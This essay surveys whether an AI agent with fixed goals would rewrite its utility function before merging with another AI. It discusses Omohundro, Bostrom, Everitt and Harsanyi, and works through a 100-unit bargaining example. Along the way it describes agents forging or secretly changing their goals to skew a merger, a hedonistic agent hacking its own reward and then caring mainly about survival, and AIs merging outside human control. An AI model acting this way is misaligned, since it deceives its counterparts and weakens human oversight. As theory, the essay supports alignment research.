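# Would an agent with fixed goals change them before merging with another agent?

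## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Much of the theory of artificial agents deals with agents that have fixed goals and judge every option by them. Such an agent has a reason not to change its goals, because if it came to want something else, it would stop working for what it wants now. It is less clear whether this reason still applies when the agent expects to merge with another. In a merger, a single successor replaces both agents, and its goals are some combination of theirs.

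Agent A wants its present goals achieved. It will soon merge with agent B, which has different goals, and the merged agent's goals will depend on what A and B each bring to the merger, including their goals. A can rewrite its own goals beforehand. If bringing different goals would give A a successor that does more to achieve its present goals, then those present goals seem to give A a reason to drop them.

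The usual argument for keeping one's goals compares a future in which A keeps pursuing them with one in which it pursues something else, and A clearly prefers the first. But a merger ends A's sole control of the future whether or not A changes its goals beforehand, and afterwards no agent pursues only A's goals. A can choose only what goes into the process that produces the successor.

### Goals as numbers

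A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

An agent's utility function includes its final goals but not its instrumental ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines final goals as "the ends that the agent values for their own sakes". An instrumental goal is one that the agent pursues as a means, as most people pursue money. The same paper credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea that certain instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom includes protecting one's own final goals among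 them and calls this goal-content integrity. If he is right, an agent protects its final goals for an instrumental reason. That reason can stop applying when circumstances change, and a merger might be such a change.

Multiplying every number in an agent's utility function by 10 also multiplies every expected utility by 10, so the agent's ranking of actions stays the same. The ranking also survives any other positive multiplier, or adding the same constant to every outcome's utility. (A negative multiplier would reverse it.) A utility function therefore has no natural unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Saying that agent A gets more utility from an outcome than agent B does is meaningless without some further convention. An agent acting alone never needs such a convention, but adding A's utility to B's requires one.

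### Changing goals, and merging

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that changes its own source code. Such a change can affect the agent's policy, which is the rule that determines what it does based on what it has observed, or its utility function. An agent that rewrites its planning code to run faster has modified itself but still wants exactly what it wanted before. The merger puzzle concerns changes to the utility function.

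We then need to distinguish two utility functions for A. The original utility function is the one A has when it decides whether to modify itself, and the adopted utility function is the one it gives itself before the merger. A uses only the original function to make the decision. That A would be pleased with the result after the change is irrelevant, because almost any agent that adopts a new goal will then approve of pursuing it.

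The computer engineer Wei Dai defined this kind of merger in July 2008 on SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) describes two AIs that build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. Dai compared this with two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company must work permanently to keep its employees serving the common interest. Dai thought that AIs could avoid this continuing effort, since each would only have to check once, while the new AI was being built, that it really would maximise the agreed function.

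Dai also mentioned a route for minds that cannot be fused. Each modifies itself to maximise the same combined function, and a trusted third party verifies and enforces the agreement. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a fictional example. Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the human and the werewolf want very different things. They could fight for control or agree to turn themselves into one consistent agent that pursues a compromise.

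In both of these cases, the self-modification is the merger itself, in which the parties agree on new goals and adopt them together. The puzzle about A concerns an earlier change to its goals, which A makes on its own, perhaps without B's knowledge, to change the resulting compromise. An agent might have good reason to accept the agreed change without having any reason to make the earlier one.

A brings its strength to the merger as well as its goals. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in an essay that *Values handshakes* quotes at length, imagines one superintelligence that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a common successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Strength sets the proportions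 of the output in this story. A successor could instead give a weight of 0.6 to one agent's utility function and 0.4 to the other's. The result would then depend on which functions go in and on the units they are written in, so A might gain by changing its goals before the merger.

### An example with 100 units

Suppose two equally strong agents, A and B, will merge. The merged agent will have 100 units of resources to divide between A's goal and B's goal. "A's share" means the amount the merged agent spends on A's goal, since A will no longer exist to own anything. Each agent's utility is the square root of its share, so if A's share is x, A's utility is √x and B's is √(100 − x).

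An even split gives each of them √50, or 7.07. A share of 60 is worth 7.75 to A, and a share of 80 is worth 8.94. If everything went to A's goal, A would get 10 and B would get 0. So A could gain at most 2.93 by pushing for more than half, but it could lose all 7.07 if the attempt goes badly wrong.

The square root is there so that each further unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Agents of this kind avoid gambles with resources. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an agent that would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. The square root yields the same choice with units in place of dollars. Forethought also points out that such an agent need not care about resources for their own sake. A and B's final goals could likewise be paperclips, knowledge or anything else that resources help to bring about.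 The square root only represents how much a given amount of resources is worth to them for achieving those goals.

### Three acts that are easy to confuse

Before the merger, A could do three things that might loosely be called changing its utility function: rescale the function, change the preferences it expresses, or leave it alone and change what B believes about it. Forethought's example of a choice between a certain 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing shows the difference between the first two.

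| A's utility for x units | 40 units for certain | Even chance of 100 or nothing | A chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 6.32 | 5 | the certain 40 |
| 10√x | 63.2 | 50 | the certain 40 |
| x | 40 | 50 | the gamble |
| 1 if x is at least 60, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | the gamble |

If A replaces √x with 10√x, it has rescaled its utility function. On its own, A would still make the same choice in every possible situation, so in that sense its goals haven't changed. But the change may matter a lot in the merger. If the successor maximises the plain sum of the two agents' utility functions, A's part of the sum is now ten times as large. If the merger rule (the procedure that turns two utility functions into one set of goals) first puts both functions on a common scale, the multiplication has no effect.

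Replacing √x with x changes A's preferences. Both functions rank a larger share above a smaller one, so they lead to the same choices between guaranteed amounts. They can lead to different choices when there is risk. The modified A takes the gamble, even though its original function assigns the gamble a value of 5 and the alternative 6.32. Changing preferences is therefore dangerous to A in a way that rescaling is not, because if the merger falls through, A is left acting on a function that its original self would not have chosen for any other purpose.

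The last row of the table comes from Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a message sent to the same list two months after the first. Dai imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. An even split suits two square-root agents well enough, but it scores 0 for both of these AIs. The shape of a utility function can decide whether a compromise has any value to an agent, which is why an agent might consider changing the shape before it negotiates. Dai also applied the right test to the merger, asking whether each AI would accept it "according to its original utility function", not whether the successor would be content.

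In the third act, A leaves its own goals unchanged and persuades B that it has some function other than √x, by lying or by showing B a forged program. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, argues that an AI has no reason to believe a stranger that sends its source code as proof of its goals, because any source code could be fake. A second commenter proposes that the two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it in a place that both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut down. This is a fair answer to the worry that the joint AI will cheat, but it does less to prevent A from bargaining on the basis of goals it never had. B can inspect every line of the joint AI's code, confirm that it maximises the agreed combination, and still not know whether the function A contributed was really A's.

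Deception and self-modification also have different drawbacks for A. If A misreports its goals, it keeps its original goals should the merger collapse, but the deception fails if B can read A's program. Self-modification passes that inspection because the modified A really has the goals it presents to B. However, A then has to keep the new goals for as long as it exists, which may not be long before a merger.

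A can follow its original utility function in deciding to replace it, and still act on a different function afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion *Is it rational to modify one's utility function?*, one participant suggests that an agent could modify its function as part of a bargaining strategy, and another replies that this is "not changing a utility function, but simply following it". The reply is correct about the decision, which A makes entirely by its original function. But if A replaces √x with x and is unexpectedly offered a gamble before the merger, it will take a gamble that it would have refused under √x.

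### Where the question comes from

No single paper or post appears to have introduced the question in this exact form. It draws on two literatures, one on whether agents preserve their goals and one on how agents with different goals bargain.

The usual starting point for work on goal preservation is Omohundro (2008), who held that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, but allowed that some exceptional systems would want to modify theirs. The work on bargaining includes two messages about mergers that Dai wrote the same year. A later post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, traces the discussion of such mergers back to "at least 2009", but the messages show that it began at least a year earlier. In those messages, though, the AIs enter the negotiation with their original goals.

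*Self-modification as a game theory problem* proposes that an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself is in the same position as an AI deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger, because each must make sure that another powerful agent will serve its goals. In the comments, someone asks how two utility functions could be combined at all, and the reply is "Weighted sum, with weights determined by bargaining." That raises the question of whether an agent should change its own utility function to prepare for the bargaining.

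*Moral Prisoners*, by the programmer Pavel Panchekha, takes a very similar step in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Before playing, the players can choose new utility functions, which they judge by their current ones. By that standard, each benefits from acquiring a distaste for being the only one to betray. This distaste makes mutual cooperation stable and still lets a player punish a partner who betrays. Panchekha's players act on their new preferences themselves, whereas A's adopted function matters mainly as an input to the merged agent's function.

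Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) state the idea most broadly in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They suggest that an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental drive to modify its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, promising and threatening, and at resisting or engaging in blackmail. Häggström (2020), a mathematician, explained on his blog that the paper re-examines the theory of Omohundro and Bostrom for an AI that has to deal with other agents. A merger is an extreme case of such dealings. An agent that modifies itself to promise or threaten more credibly will still exist, with its new goals, to keep the promise or carry out the threat, but an agent that merges will not, so it has to judge the change almost wholly by what its successor does.

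## Why an agent would keep its goals, and the exceptions already admitted

An agent that expects to go on alone judges a change of goals by what its later self would do, and by that test keeping its current goals is almost always better. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, counted protecting one's utility function among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Designers don't have to build this drive in, because any system that has goals and can plan ahead has a reason to protect those goals.

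In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) argued that a system that can rewrite its own software has a lot to gain, since a faster algorithm will improve its performance for the rest of its existence. But a mistake that alters its goals will do damage for just as long. He imagined an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a random mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. He concluded that a system planning to improve itself will want to state its goals explicitly and guard them.

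Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument its usual form. An agent whose final goals concern the future is more likely to act on them later if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom limits this to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns more. He also suggests that keeping final goals unchanged, which he calls goal-content integrity, is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent can copy itself or switch bodies, so the survival of any particular copy may not matter to it as long as something with the same goals continues. This is also why A could agree to a merger that replaces it, if the successor does enough for A's goals.

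The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows the pill would lead him to kill people, and he doesn't want people to be killed. He would be happy with his new desires after taking it, but he makes the decision based on the desires he has now.

### The argument as a formula

Let u be A's original utility function and u′ the function that A is thinking of adopting. A should choose the u′ that maximises

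E[ u | A's later self acts on u′ ]

where E stands for expected value. The quantity to maximise is u throughout, and u′ matters only because it determines what the later self does. The claim that agents keep their goals is the claim that u′ = u gives the highest value.

A cannot get a higher expected u by replacing u with another function u′. If A keeps u, its later self will pick an available action with the highest expected u. If A adopts u′, its later self will choose from the same actions, so its choice cannot have a higher expected u.

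In the earlier choice between a certain 40 units and a gamble, if A had adopted x, it would take the gamble, which its original function, √x, ranks lower. If A had adopted 10√x, it would take the 40 units, just as it would under √x, so adopting 10√x is as good as keeping √x. Keeping u is therefore always among the best options, though it may not be the only one.

The proof assumes that A has the same available actions, with the same consequences, whichever function it has. If other agents treated A differently depending on its goals, the actions and consequences would differ between the two functions, and the comparison would no longer be valid.

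In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires, in line with Bostrom's conjecture. A bias still allows exceptions. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers whether existing accounts, such as those based on probability, are adequate. For A, the formula defines promotion, so an action promotes A's goals to the extent that it raises the expected value of u.

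### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and looked for conditions under which the argument fails. In their model of utility modification, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't want to change selects its current function again. After each action the agent receives an observation. Its utility at each step is a number between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ (gamma) makes later steps count for less. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's power over itself by letting it make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent's performance by its first utility function, whatever function it has later.

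Agents can be divided into three kinds, according to which utility function they use to evaluate the future and whether they consider how a modification would change their later behaviour.

| Agent | Function it uses to evaluate the future | Takes account of changes in its later behaviour | Attitude to changing its own function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have at the time | makes no difference to the result | seeks it |
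| Ignorant | its current one | no | indifferent |
| Realistic | its current one | yes | avoids harmful changes |

Everitt and colleagues' running example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a command. A hedonistic agent will type the command because it expects to evaluate each future position with the utility function it will have by then. Its total utility is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No way of playing chess can give a higher total, because 1 is the most the agent can get at any step. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent will care only about surviving so that it can keep getting the maximum utility.

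The ignorant agent values chess victories both now and in the future, but when it predicts its future moves, it assumes it will still choose them as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It therefore sees no difference between the bug command and an ordinary keystroke. It may change its goals by accident, or damage its circuitry, without expecting any loss.

A realistic agent does not use the bug command. It predicts that with a constant utility function, it would have no reason to play good chess. It judges this outcome by its current utility function, which values winning, so the command has a lower expected value than a good move. This is the formula from the previous section, extended over many time steps. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates them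 by its current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal plan of a realistic agent is safe, in the sense that each later version of the agent still chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function. This is stronger than an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who proved that at least one optimal plan involves no self-modification. Hibbard's guarantee is weak because it also holds for the ignorant agent, which may well follow another plan that looks equally good to it.

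The agent may still make harmless modifications, such as rescaling its utility function. The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent gets into. A later version might behave badly in a situation that the agent's own plan rules out, but this would not reduce utility under the original function because the situation never comes up.

### The assumption that a merger breaks

The model assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions but not to its utility function. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption modification independence. First, the agent's beliefs about what it will observe depend on its past actions and observations but not on any changes it has made to itself. Second, its utility functions don't depend on those changes either, so the agent doesn't care about its own goals as such. They describe the first part as "mainly a technical assumption", reasonable if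 the agent's internals have enough integrity that its observations cannot depend on its self-modifications.

That is fair for a chess program, since changing the program's utility function doesn't change the board. It isn't true of A, because the merger procedure uses A's utility function to build the successor, and everything that happens afterwards depends on the successor's goals. For A, the successor's behaviour is part of how the world responds. Two versions of A that differ only in their utility functions could therefore take the same actions before the merger and face different futures.

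The proof for realistic agents begins with an optimal plan that involves no self-modification. Such a plan exists because the proof assumes modification independence, meaning that later actions, observations and utilities don't depend on earlier modifications. If they do depend on them, there may be no such plan, and the best plan might begin with a change of goals.

Another limit of the model is that it covers only changes an agent makes to its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues refer readers to work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring for a model in which the environment can change the agent. In a merger, A chooses only one input to the successor's function, and the rest comes from B and the merger rule.

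Even a rescaling, which is harmless in the model, can matter in a merger if the successor maximises a plain sum of the two functions. Preferences about situations that A would never have got into by itself may also start to matter, because the successor will have both agents' resources and may face choices that neither would have faced alone.

A realistic agent would still decide the same way in a merger. If A correctly predicts how the merger will respond to each possible u′, and evaluates the results by u, it will choose whatever is best by u. Everitt and colleagues call good performance by this standard "nearly tautological" for a realistic agent. In their model, such an agent does well by its original function and also keeps it, or swaps it only for one that leads to equally good choices. In a merger, however, the agent might have to give up its original function in order to do well by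 it.

### The exceptions

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the claim that an agent would keep its goals, and Bostrom allowed four. Neither list includes a merger. Omohundro attributes all three of his to the fact that an agent's utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world. In most of the exceptions on both lists, one half of modification independence fails.

An agent can have goals about its own goals. Omohundro describes a utility function that counts the total future time during which the function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The agent maximises this function best by overwriting it. He calls the example very obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent with the final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. He compares this to people who decide to have a child. They may expect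 to come to value the child for its own sake, though they don't especially value it when they decide. One possible explanation is that they already want to be a person who cares about someone in that way. Agents like these change their goals because they want the change itself. A is different because √x depends on the resources spent on A's goal, not on whether A has that goal.

Both authors also mention that storing a complicated utility function takes up memory, so an agent might delete a part that is very unlikely to affect any decision. Omohundro thinks this improbable. The model of Everitt and colleagues has no penalty for using memory, so the case doesn't arise. Before a merger, such a deletion would be riskier than it looks, because the deleted part might have affected one of the successor's decisions.

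The remaining exceptions arise because other agents respond to an agent's goals. Omohundro credits one of them to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent can add to its utility function a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when the punishment also harms the agent, and then show the new function to its opponent. The opponent now has reason to believe that an attack would bring retaliation. The agent has to retaliate only if this deterrent fails, and it will then use resources on a punishment that would have been a waste under its original function.

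Bostrom lists social preferences as one exception. When others care what an agent's goals are, the agent might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. For example, B might offer A better terms if A adopts goals that B finds less objectionable.

### Social signalling

The exception closest to a merger is what Bostrom calls social signalling. It applies when other agents can perceive an agent's goals and use them to predict its behaviour. An agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its side. It could then make honouring its commitments a final goal and let the partners verify the change. Bostrom adds that agents able to change their goals flexibly and transparently could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

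Suppose A values x units of resources at √x and has 36 units, worth 6 to it. B offers A 28 units now if A will afterwards do a job that uses 15 of A's units and is worth much more to B than the 28 units. If both keep the agreement, A ends with 49 units, worth 7. But once A receives the 28 units, it has 64, worth 8, and doing the job would reduce that to 7. If A still acts on √x, it will keep the units and refuse to do the job. B can predict this, so it makes no deal and A stays at 6.

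Now suppose A changes its function to √x, minus 2 if it breaks a promise. After receiving the units, it gets 7 from doing the job and 8 − 2 = 6 from refusing, so it does the job. B inspects the new function and agrees to the deal. The result is worth 7 by A's original function, compared with 6 if A had kept its goals.

This doesn't contradict the proof for a lone agent. If B handed over the units whatever A's goals were, A would do best to keep √x and end up with 8. The change helps A only because B's decision depends on A's function, and only if B can see that function. This is one reason Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's proposal requires the utility function to be at least partly observable. If A made the change in secret, it would be bound to do the job and receive nothing extra for it.

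Philosophers have debated the same kind of case without reference to AI. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2022), by Duncan MacIntosh, defends the view that when forming an intention would advance a person's aim, it can be rational to change the aim to one that acting on the intention would advance. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a prisoner who wants a short sentence would have to come to care more about keeping promises than about time in jail. Some would call this change irrational bad faith, but MacIntosh replies that their view leads to contradictions.

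### How a merger differs from signalling

A merger resembles signalling because in both cases A changes its goals because something outside A will respond to them, and A judges the change by its original function. If B also reads A's function during the negotiation and offers better or worse terms based on what it finds, then A is signalling.

In a merger, however, the adopted function has a further effect. It becomes an input to the successor. If v is B's utility function and M is the merger rule, A should choose the u′ that maximises

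E[ u | the successor acts on M(u′, v) ]

A lone agent that keeps u is guaranteed a later self that will maximise u. When A merges with another agent, no choice of u′ guarantees this, because the successor's goals also depend on v. A wants the u′ that, combined with v, produces the successor that does most for u. That u′ might be u itself, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

A's choice of utility function affects the successor separately from any effect it has on B. Suppose A and B each give their utility function to a trusted builder in a sealed file. The builder combines the two functions, constructs the successor, and destroys the files. B never learns A's function, so A cannot gain anything by impressing B, but A's choice still affects what the successor does.

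The two cases also differ in who acts on the new goals. After promising, A was still there to do the job, but a merging A may never act on the function it adopts. It could adopt a function that would make it behave terribly by its original standards, as long as it merged before acting on it and the merger produced a good successor.

In a footnote, Bostrom discusses evidential decision theory, on which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that the others had done the same. But he notes that it could get an equivalent result without changing its goals, by acting at each moment as if it had the altruistic ones. A merging agent cannot do this if the builder reads its utility function directly, because after the merger A has no further chance to act as if it had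 other goals. It has to supply a different function, either by adopting one or by forging it.

### The timing objection

All of this assumes that dropping a goal is normally a mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it isn't a failure of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone as instrumentally rational insofar as "she adopts suitable means to her ends". Southan and colleagues reason that an agent can take the means to a goal while it has that goal. Once the agent drops the goal, it is no longer one of the agent's ends, so there is no time when the agent has the goal and neglects the means to it.

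They call this kind of rationality means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which concerns whether one has good reasons for one's ends. An agent might be open to criticism for giving up a worthwhile end. But Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument is supposed to work for almost any final goal, however strange, so it cannot depend on the goal being worth keeping.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan agreed that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and can therefore be rational. But he and his co-authors deny that rationality forbids giving the goal up. They do not predict that AIs will change their goals.

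The strongest reply in that discussion comes from a critic who adapts one of the paper's own examples. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to the objection, Marian isn't irrational to leave the button alone, because she paints on the first day, when she has the goal, and no longer has it on the second. The critic answers that her mistake is deciding on the first day not to press. At that point she wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses, so she fails to take a necessary means to her goal.

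Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then no longer has the goal when the failure comes. The critic responds that it does not matter whether Marian still has the goal at that point, because means-irrationality consists of not taking the necessary means to a goal, whether or not the agent later experiences the result as a failure.

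The critic is right about an agent like A. A's utility function ranks outcomes by how much of the world's resources go to A's goal, regardless of whether A will still care about that goal. A evaluates modifying itself by the same ranking as any other action. If abandoning the goal leads to a worse outcome as measured by √x, A has a better option and will take it.

The objection is stronger against an agent that only intends to bring about some end and has no settled way of evaluating futures in which it has dropped that intention. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant observed that the usual risk argument is about agents that add up the value of all future states using their present values. An agent that used the values it would have at each future time would want to give itself very easy goals straight away, as a hedonistic agent does. Southan answered that his argument assumes neither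 kind of agent, because abandoning a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything and just leaves nothing dissatisfied. He and his co-authors are right that having a goal is not enough to make an agent protect it. The agent must also use the goal to judge a future in which it no longer has that goal, which is half of the condition that Everitt and colleagues found.

The critic's reply depends on an agent needing to keep its goal in order to achieve it. The critic allows for "the usual exceptions", and a merger can be one. Suppose that on the second day Marian will hand the job to a painter who must follow some combination of her wishes and those of a housemate who wants the wall red. Pressing the button now would preserve the wish she hands over, but it wouldn't settle how much of the wall will be blue. If some other wish, combined with the housemate's, would lead the painter to use more blue, then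 by the critic's own principle Marian should adopt that wish and not press the button.

If Southan and colleagues' objection is right, A can replace its goal with any other before the merger without being irrational, even if the new goal produces a terrible successor by √x. But suppose A keeps √x when adopting another function would have produced the best successor by √x. If A maximises expected utility, it has failed to take the required means to a goal it still had. Keeping its goals is therefore the only choice A could make about them before such a merger that violates means-rationality.

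## How two agents can merge, and what the merged agent wants

To choose the best u′, A has to know how the merger rule M uses it. The simplest case is an honest merger, in which A and B both bring their original functions. Even then, A would merge only if it preferred merging to fighting B or making a treaty with it.

### What a merger saves

Suppose A and B fight over the 100 units, each has an even chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 20 units. The winner keeps 80, worth 8.94, and the loser gets nothing, so each expects 4.47. An even split is worth 7.07 to each. Even if the fight destroyed nothing, it would be worth only 5 to each agent. Each agent values the fight as much as a certain 20 units, since √20 is 4.47, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 20. Forethought similarly argues that a relatively small offer can make cooperation more attractive to a risk-averse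 AI than an attempt at takeover.

A treaty avoids the fight but has to be enforced. If A and B split the units evenly, stay separate, and each spend 5 units on watching and deterring the other, each has 45 left for its goal, which are worth 6.71 to it. A merged agent can spend those 10 units on the two goals instead, because no second party is left to break the agreement. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves.

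Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily until a single agent remained. Minds that cannot be fused might stop at two groups, because they need a trusted third party to enforce the agreement and none would be left.

### What the agents combine

All this assumes that A and B each have a utility function that a builder could read and copy into a third program. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their code contains no explicit utility function. If such a network has goals, they are encoded in billions of numbers, perhaps so mixed up with its knowledge and habits of reasoning that nobody could separate them. In that case, the builder would have no definite utility functions to combine.

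Two AIs might merge without writing down either one's goals as a formula. They could find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of the two evaluations. They would still need to understand the evaluations well enough to set the weights, because a score of 5 from one network may not mean the same as a score of 5 from the other. Alternatively, they could negotiate directly over the successor's design and build it together, a little like two parents raising a child with some of the values of each.

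Engineers already "merge" neural networks by averaging their internal numbers. This is a different kind of merging, and the new network's goals won't necessarily be a compromise between the old networks' goals.

Some AIs might be unable to merge even if their goals were perfectly clear. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the example of a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people shut it down or change how it works. It apparently couldn't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way, because the merged AI would have to both accept human control and not accept it.

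These are serious doubts about whether real systems could carry out the mergers Dai described. They don't apply to A and B, whose utility functions are known exactly, but they limit what we can conclude from the example about other agents.

### Why a weighted sum

Dai's successor maximises a weighted average of the two functions. The main argument for this form comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was asking how society should weigh the interests of its members. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved what is now called the aggregation theorem. Applied to a merger, it has two conditions:

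- A, B and the successor all maximise expected utility.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for both A and B, the successor ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for one of them, the successor ranks it higher.

The second condition is a version of the Pareto principle. A prospect here means a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If both conditions hold, the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of A's and B's, with positive weights.

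Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the reasoning with fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Both of them like coconuts least, so give a successor's utility for two coconuts the value 0. Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

- **They win together.** On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
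- **Only one wins.** On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

In both arrangements, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither minds which arrangement they get, so by the Pareto condition the successor must be indifferent too. In the arrangement where they win or lose together, the successor's expected utility is half the value of "apple for Ann and strawberry for Bob". In the arrangement where exactly one wins, it is half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. Since the successor is indifferent, these are equal, so the value of the two fruits together is the sum of their separate values.

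The weights come from cases where only one person's fruit varies. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the successor must rank every gamble exactly as Ann does. The utilities it assigns to her fruit must then be her own utilities multiplied by a positive constant, which is Ann's weight. Bob's weight arises in the same way.

The fruit argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. This assumption fails for A and B, because 80 units for A leaves only 20 for B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that mathematicians have proved a version of the theorem without this assumption, but in that version more than one set of weights may fit.

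*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a related result without assuming that the successor maximises expected utility. It shows that every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the two agents' expected utilities. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. Two agents negotiating sensibly should end up with such a plan, since otherwise at least one could gain without the other losing anything.

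The proof is geometric. Each possible plan is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the successor can choose between plans at random, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. At any point on the outer edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights on the two utility functions. In the 100-unit example, the line at the even split gives equal weights, and the line at an 80-20 split in A's favour gives A's function twice the weight of B's.

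Any efficient bargain leads to the same result as maximizing some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. But the agents might have reached the bargain by negotiating over shares or using a quite different rule, rather than by choosing weights, and someone could work out the weights afterwards.

### Why the weights stay open

Let w be the weight on A's function and 1 − w the weight on B's. The successor maximises w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x), and the best share for A is

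x = 100w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight on A's function | A's share | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 0.55 | 59.9 | 7.74 | 6.33 |
| 0.6 | 69.2 | 8.32 | 5.55 |
| 0.67 | 80 | 8.94 | 4.47 |
| 0.9 | 98.8 | 9.94 | 1.10 |

With square-root functions, a weight of 0.6 gives A more than 69 units, so it doesn't produce the 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks in Scott Alexander's story. That mix takes a weight of about 0.55.

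Every row of the table is Pareto-optimal, and so is giving A everything. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, makes this point about two nations that build an AI together. A policy that serves one nation and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, but nobody would expect both nations to agree to it. Efficiency is a reason for A and B to choose one of the rows, but they have to bargain over which one.

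In ethics, impartiality can determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being, which implies that everyone's utility must count on the same scale. But this requires a way to compare different people's well-being, and if A wants paperclips and B wants thumbtacks, there may be no well-being to compare.

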